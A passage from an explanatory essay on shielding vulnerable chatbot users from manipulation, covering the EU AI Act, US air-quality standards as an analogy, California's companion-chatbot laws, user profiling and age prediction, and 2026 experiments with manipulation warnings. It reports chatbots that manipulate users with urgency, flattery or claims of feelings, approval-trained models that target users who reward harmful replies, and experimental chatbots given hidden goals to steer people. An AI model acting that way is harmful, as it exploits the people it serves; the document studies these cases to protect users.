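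The list of vulnerabilities may leave the most susceptible users unprotected. Under the guidelines, a social or economic situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt, but loneliness, which anybody may experience, does not count as such a situation in itself. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but only if the system uses one of the banned techniques.

The exhausted reader of the resignation message fits this list badly. Three sleepless nights are unrelated to age and are not a disability in the usual sense, and having nobody to call looks like loneliness, which is not on the list. The lack of savings might count if it amounts to poverty. If the reader had savings, Article 5(1)(b) would probably not apply, even if the chatbot had learned to look for this kind of exhaustion. An experienced user with a long-term psychiatric disability has a much clearer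 claim under the Act than someone in the first week of an undiagnosed illness.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also protect a company when distortion results from factors outside the system that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. They add that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. This approach would protect the tutor that explains the seasons to someone with a unique reaction to mention of the Earth's axis.

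### Sensitive groups in air quality standards

Air quality regulators measure how people react, while advertising law relies mostly on imagined reactions. The US Clean Air Act (1970) requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". According to a Senate report on the bill, the limits should protect particularly sensitive citizens, such as people with asthma or emphysema, who breathe ordinary outdoor air in their daily lives. The EPA should base the limits on a representative sample of the sensitive group, not on a single person in it. The report excluded people who depend on a controlled indoor environment, such as patients in intensive care.

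The EPA's first limit for lead, in 1978, shows how this works. Young children were the sensitive group, and the agency took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child. It aimed to keep 99.5 per cent of children below that level. Children's blood lead varies even where the air is the same, and the EPA described the variation with a curve on which each standard deviation multiplies the level by 1.3. On such a curve, 99.5 per cent of children fall below

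typical level × 1.3^2.58, or about twice the typical level.

The typical blood lead level therefore had to be about 15. The EPA estimated that 12 of these micrograms came from food, dust and other sources, which left 3 for the air. Each microgram of lead in a cubic metre of air added about 2 to the blood, so the EPA set the limit at 3 / 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

This is a quantile guarantee inside a subgroup, with δ equal to 0.5 per cent. It left out one child in 200 by design and did not limit how far above 30 that child's level could be. In 2008, the EPA cut the limit to 0.15 and used a different kind of standard, based on the average IQ loss, about two points, among children exposed to air at the limit.

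Short bursts of sulphur dioxide can make breathing difficult for people with asthma when they exercise. The EPA decided that the bursts were not a public health problem and needed no separate limit. In *American Lung Association v. EPA* (1998), a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not adequately explained why the effects on this small group were not a public health problem.

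But the Act doesn't require the EPA to protect everyone from everything. For pollutants such as lead, scientists know of no level that is safe for everyone, so protecting the most sensitive person could mean banning all emissions, the equivalent of a chatbot that never responds. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but wrote separately that the Act does not require the agency to eliminate every risk.

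A regulator of chatbots could copy the structure of the lead standard by naming a sensitive group, choosing the share of that group to protect and working backwards to a limit on the chatbot. It could not yet copy the calculation, which the EPA could do because a blood test shows how much lead a child has absorbed, because no test shows how much of someone's decision to resign came from a chatbot. Air limits also have to apply to everyone in a city, even when they are set to protect children with asthma, because everyone there breathes much the same air, whereas a chatbot can reply differently to different people.

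### Children and companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, applies several standards to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs and keep up a relationship with them. If a *reasonable person* would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is an AI. For *all* users, the company must have a published protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the company *knows a user is a minor*, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

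SB 243 regulates outputs and procedures, not how much a chatbot may influence anybody, so a company that follows its protocol can comply even if some users come to harm. The duties to minors depend on what the company knows about a user's age, which makes age estimation important in practice.

A second California bill, AB 1064, was much stricter. It would have forbidden companies to offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, or putting agreement with a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243. He supported its aim but feared that its broad restrictions could unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors using these products. He also argued that young people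 need to learn to use AI safely, which they can't do if the law bars them from using it.

The words "foreseeably capable" make the governor's concern plausible. A language model's output is partly random, so almost any reply has some probability. Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one reply in ten million. If children receive 100 million replies a week, about ten will encourage it. The company can foresee this from its own tests, so it can't truthfully claim that the chatbot is incapable of it. Under SB 243, the same company could point to its protocol. AB 1064 therefore comes close to requiring the impossible guarantee, because it demands a chatbot that could never produce certain replies, even though it doesn't assume a child who might react to anything.

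Supporters of the bill could answer that it covered only chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship, so a child could still have used an ordinary homework assistant. They might add that if no company can make an artificial friend that never encourages self-harm, perhaps children shouldn't have one. This is a reasonable position, and some legislators have adopted it openly. The GUARD Act, which the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, proposed to ban AI companions for minors. A direct ban at least makes clear what children would lose, which companies and courts would have to discover for themselves under a standard that nobody can meet. Neither approach protects the vulnerable adults in the chat logs, who would go on using the same products.

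In the EU, the next decision may come with the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on manipulative design, addictive features and personalised practices that exploit consumers' weaknesses. The European Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it will not bind companies for some time. In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent. For now, adults who use a chatbot in the EU depend mainly on the average-consumer standard, the rule for foreseeable vulnerable groups and the bans in the AI Act.

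### Why regulators gave up the strictest standard

The table compares these rules with the formal guarantees. The match is loose, because most of them have no numerical cap.

| Rule | Whose reaction counts | Closest formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| US advertising law in 1944 | Anyone, including ignorant and credulous people | Worst-case, but only for misleading claims |
| FTC policy since 1983 | Reasonable consumers, or ordinary members of a targeted group | Quantile, with an unstated share |
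| EU consumer law | The average consumer, or the average member of a group | A cap for one typical person in each group |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Any person with a listed vulnerability | Worst-case within listed groups, but only for significant harm |
| US limit for lead, 1978 | A representative sample of young children | Quantile within a subgroup |
| California's SB 243 | Mostly nobody's, because it regulates outputs | None |
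| California's AB 1064 (vetoed) | Nobody's, but the chatbot must never produce certain replies | Worst-case over outputs |

Regulators moved away from the strictest standard mainly because of the burden it would put on everyone else. It would have stopped bakers from selling Danish pastry, kept ordinary imports off German shelves and closed factories, and Newsom thought it might deprive teenagers of a technology they will need. The law stayed strict where that burden was small or the harm was grave. For example, banning false claims about youth deprives nobody of anything they need, and a swimmer who believes a false claim that they can't sink may drown.

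None of this required evidence that few people were being hurt. The FTC relied on its own sense of language to judge that hardly anyone would take "invisible" literally, and the European judges presumed what an egg buyer would expect. Such judgments work fairly well for pastry and eggs, since a mistaken buyer loses little. They are a weaker basis for rules on chatbots, whose effects on the most susceptible users are uncertain and potentially severe.

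The legal standards also depend on whether users belong to a recognisable group. If the susceptible users under policy A are all children, every regime in the table except the lead standard has some rule that might apply to them. But if they have only a lack of sleep in common, none of these rules clearly protects them as a group.

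## Adjusting protection to the individual user

A chatbot company can protect exhausted people even if no law recognises them as a group. If a user mentions three sleepless nights, the company could have the chatbot treat that user more carefully and leave everyone else's replies unchanged. The cap τ on the effect m would then be lower for users who seem vulnerable than for everyone else. This eases the conflict between protecting vulnerable people and being useful to the rest, but it works only for people the company identifies correctly.

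### How companies sort their users

To sort users, the company collects signals about each one, and a classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the user is vulnerable. If the probability passes a threshold, the chatbot changes its behaviour. A user who thinks the classifier is wrong can then appeal.

ChatGPT uses several signals to predict a user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and the times of day when the user is active. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. A prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and if OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the safer settings.

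Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically moved users it classifies as minors into a separate version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also doesn't use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The rule against implying feelings addresses a pattern in the Stanford chat logs, where conversations went on longer after a chatbot implied that it was sentient. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when the app is unavailable, and they receive alerts in some high-risk situations, as Infobae's *Qué medidas de seguridad incluye 'ChatGPT para Adolescentes'* (2026) reports.

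An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly classified as a teenager can appeal by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

Appeals correct only the mistake of placing adults in the teen version, because a 15-year-old with an adult account usually has no reason to complain. OpenAI admits on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only available figure comes from the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the system at times mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With about 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people.

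Other companies sort users by age too. In 2025, Google began estimating some American users' ages from signals such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watched. Infobae compares OpenAI's approach to the teen accounts on Meta's Instagram, which have stricter limits on content and chats. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and barred minors from open-ended conversations. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. If a user mentions being a minor, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025, the company was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age.

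Companies detect distress from the conversation itself. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Anthropic uses a classifier to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction, and shows the user a banner with helplines when it finds them. In outside tests, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and did not drop the issue when they tried to change the subject. But Claude often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere, Common Sense Media concluded, and the organisation advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

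Adults who use ChatGPT can also nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert, if that person accepts, through a feature announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff, who aim to review the case within an hour, decide whether to send the alert. It gives the general reason for concern but no details of the chat. This could help someone who has a worried sister, but not the exhausted reader of the resignation message, who has nobody to call.

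These systems restrict what the chatbot may write, show the user a helpline or bring in another person. None of them caps m. The careful version of a chatbot presumably has a smaller effect on vulnerable people than the ordinary one, but the companies' announcements don't report how much smaller.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 0.15 per cent of them are vulnerable in some specified way. That is about the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

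| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not vulnerable | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12 per cent. With p again as the true share of cases, r as the detection rate and e as the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)e).

The result is low because p is tiny, as with tests for a rare disease. Age prediction is easier because minors are common. If it caught 88 per cent of 100 million minors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 800 million adults, 69 per cent of its flags would be correct, despite the higher rate of false alarms.

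Lowering the threshold would catch more vulnerable users but also cause more false alarms. A detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of other users would miss only 15 vulnerable people, but it would flag almost 100,000 others.

Where to set the threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. Let B be the benefit of protection to someone who needs it, C its cost to someone who doesn't, and q the probability that a particular user is vulnerable. Protection is worth applying when qB is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

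q > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of a measure is 50 times the harm, the threshold is about 2 per cent. A flagged user in the example has a 12 per cent chance of being vulnerable, which is easily enough to justify a calmer tone or a helpline banner. If the benefit is only twice the harm, as it might be for telling a relative, the threshold is 33 per cent, so the flag alone doesn't justify telling one.

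This is a good reason to have people review a case before sending an alert. If reviewers confirmed 95 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about 1,280 vulnerable users and 500 others would still be flagged, so 72 per cent of alerts would be right. However, the number of vulnerable users missed would rise from 150 to about 220.

### What the company can promise to the 150

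The company can give the 150 missed people only the guarantee it gives everyone. It could truthfully guarantee the lower cap to every flagged user, but vulnerable users can't know whether they have been flagged.

Suppose the ordinary version of the chatbot makes vulnerable users 20 percentage points more likely to do something harmful, and the careful version makes them 1 point more likely. Without a detector, the chatbot would cause 300 additional harmful acts among the 1,500. With it, the expected number is

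1,350 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.2 = 13.5 + 30 = 43.5.

The average effect on vulnerable users falls from 20 points to 2.9, so a subgroup guarantee with a cap of 3 per cent would hold for them as a whole. But the cap in a worst-case guarantee still could not be lower than 20 per cent, and the missed tenth of vulnerable users would now suffer more than two thirds of the group's harm.

The detector may keep missing the same 150 people, such as those who use euphemisms for suicide, write in a language that is rare in its training data or never mention their troubles. If it missed people purely by chance, checking everyone again the next week would catch most of them. The people it repeatedly missed would form a subgroup of their own, with an effect of 20 points. The company probably couldn't list them as a group, because it would have to detect them first.

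### Objections to profiling users for their protection

A company that identifies vulnerable users could use that information to exploit them. Training a model on user approval can already lead it to single out users who reward harmful replies, and a label marking vulnerable users would make this easier. One safeguard is to use the label only to tighten the rules. A program outside the chatbot could use the label to choose between approved versions of the chatbot, without storing it where sales or advertising systems could read it. OpenAI has decided not to show advertisements in accounts it predicts belong to minors, which removes one motive for misuse.

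Such a barrier doesn't stop a chatbot from inferring vulnerability from the conversation. If the company refused to build a detector, the chatbot could still make that inference, but the company wouldn't be using the information to protect users. An auditor could check for exploitation with matched messages like those of Jiang and colleagues.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, and almost all of them get nothing in return. In the example, the system examines 998,500 people who aren't vulnerable in order to find some of the 1,500 who are. If staff reviewed every flag, they would look into 9,985 of these people who aren't vulnerable. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports a similar complaint from adults whom ChatGPT mistook for teenagers, who had to give up more personal information to correct the mistake.

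Defenders of monitoring can reply that a chatbot has to process every message anyway, so an automatic check reveals little more if the company doesn't keep the result. This is fairly convincing for a temporary banner, but less so for human review or a permanent label on an account. People who know staff may read what they write about suicide might also stop writing about it. The detector would then miss them, and they would lose whatever help the chatbot could have given.

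Restrictions can themselves do harm. An adult with depression may want to write a dark novel, and a teenager may need frank information about sex or eating disorders. Closing a teenager's account could cut off a conversation that was helping, and it gives other teenagers a reason to lie about their age. Assuming that a diagnosis makes an adult unable to handle an ordinary answer can also be insulting.

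Much of this objection applies to particular restrictions rather than to protection in general. The careful version could meet a lower cap on manipulation by avoiding urgency, flattery and claims to have feelings, and still answer the same questions. The 9,985 people flagged by mistake would then lose very little. Refusals are harder to defend, since the person refused may be the one who most needs an answer. The blood thinner patient in the earlier example would be worse off with a chatbot that refused to discuss his symptoms.

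Vulnerability may also show only partway through a conversation. Suppose a user starts with the population's 0.15 per cent chance of being in a manic episode. The user mentions hardly sleeping, which is 20 times as common among people in such an episode, and the probability rises to 2.9 per cent. A few messages later, the user describes a plan to put all their savings into a new company. If that is 30 times as common among people in an episode, and the two clues are independent, the probability rises to 47 per cent. By then the chatbot may have praised the plan several times under the ordinary cap.

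Switching to the careful version doesn't undo that praise. If the lower cap is 2 percentage points for the whole conversation and the first ten replies have already added 5 points of risk, the company has broken the guarantee before the detector raises an alarm. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to make its early replies to every user mild enough for someone who later turns out to be vulnerable.

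Models also have difficulty changing course, because they tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Anthropic tested this by having newer models continue real conversations from older ones. In conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. In a separate set of conversations where the older model may have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 per cent of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. Some of these conversations may have needed little correction, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and willingness to disagree. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the gap suggests that models can recognise a suicidal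 user more easily than they can withdraw their own encouragement.

### A strict default that users can relax

A company could give everyone the careful version by default and let them switch to the ordinary one, instead of trying to identify vulnerable people. This requires no monitoring and applies from the first message. It also protects people who never reveal their condition, as long as they leave the setting alone.

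If a share u of vulnerable users switch, and the effects are the same as before, the average effect on vulnerable users is 1 + 19u percentage points. The average with the detector was 2.9 points, so the strict default does better only if fewer than 10 per cent of them switch, which is the share that the detector missed. If half switched, the average would be 10.5 points. People who are attached to a chatbot's flattery seem especially likely to switch it back on.

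A company could combine the two methods by running the detector only on people who have switched from the strict version. If half of the 1,500 vulnerable users switch and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, 75 remain unprotected, and the average effect falls to just under 2 points. People who value their privacy could avoid the monitoring by keeping the strict version.

OpenAI's treatment of uncertain ages resembles a strict default, except that users have to prove their age to leave it. A passport settles whether someone is 18, usually for good, but no document can show that a person isn't about to have a manic episode, and someone already in one may sincerely insist that they are well. A waiting period would help. If a request to relax the rules took effect after three days, a person who made it during a crisis might have recovered or spoken to somebody by then. Users could also choose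 their own rules while they are well, as adults do when they nominate a trusted contact.

A company could let users relax the limits on topics but keep the limits on pressure for everybody. Users have good reasons to turn on violent fiction or blunt criticism, but hardly anyone needs a chatbot that invents deadlines to rush them. Keeping the limits on pressure would protect the exhausted reader from the urgent resignation message without anyone having to find out that they were tired.

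### Warnings for the user

Another kind of protection warns the user without changing the chatbot. Two experiments in 2026 tested such warnings during live conversations.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, for example pushing the person towards risky investments. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply they received had a tag naming the kind of pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the wording and explained the tactic and the hidden motive.

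Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a scale from 0 to 100 without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their stated willingness to follow its advice. No group saw the same warnings attached to an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people learned to recognise manipulation or stopped believing anything the chatbot wrote.

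The tags were also unrealistically accurate, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. An outside tool would have to infer them from the text. When Smith and colleagues had a language model do this, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators hardly more often than by chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that reads only the text. It appears as an animated dog beside the chat and barks when a classifier detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The researchers asked 150 American adults to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use these patterns at ten set points. Four groups of 30 each used a different version of the tool, and a fifth group of 30 had no tool.

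| Version | Share of steered choices where people followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no tool. In a choice between two hotels, the chatbot favoured the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without the tool chose that hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who received dismissable warnings. Having to write a reply to the other warning may have annoyed people, but the two kinds of warning didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing people to reflect makes a warning worse.

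False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use. In the group with dismissible warnings, the classifier missed about 13 per cent of the planned manipulative replies and flagged about 23 per cent of the others. More than a third of the replies were planned to be manipulative, so about two thirds of the alarms were for those replies. If only 1 per cent of replies were manipulative, the same error rates would make about 4 per cent of alarms correct. A user who got about 25 false warnings for every correct one would probably turn the warnings off.

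Neither experiment reports whether warnings worked better or worse for the most susceptible participants. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's steering more often. But they measured trust after the conversation, when the chatbot or the warnings could already have changed it, and they didn't test whether the warnings helped less for people who trusted AI more. Four in five participants flagged nothing. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more manipulative replies but were not reliably better at resisting the chatbot.

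The warnings in Smith and colleagues' study could also have barely helped some people, despite the average result. Individual changes in belief varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of 25 points without the warnings and nearly 23 with them. If the changes followed a bell curve, the 5 per cent of people who moved furthest towards the chatbot's goal moved about 67 points without the warnings and 50 with them. That is a reduction of only a quarter, compared with 78 per cent for the average change. Some of this movement is random, so these figures overstate the chatbot's effect on these people.

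Warnings may work less well for some vulnerable people. An exhausted reader may dismiss a notice without taking it in, and someone who believes that a chatbot is revealing a conspiracy might take a warning as proof that somebody wants to silence it. A lonely user may trust the chatbot more than the tool that criticises it. But a warning could also give an isolated person a second opinion they would otherwise lack. At a rate of 0.15 per cent, the 638 participants in the two experiments would be expected to include about one person who was planning suicide.
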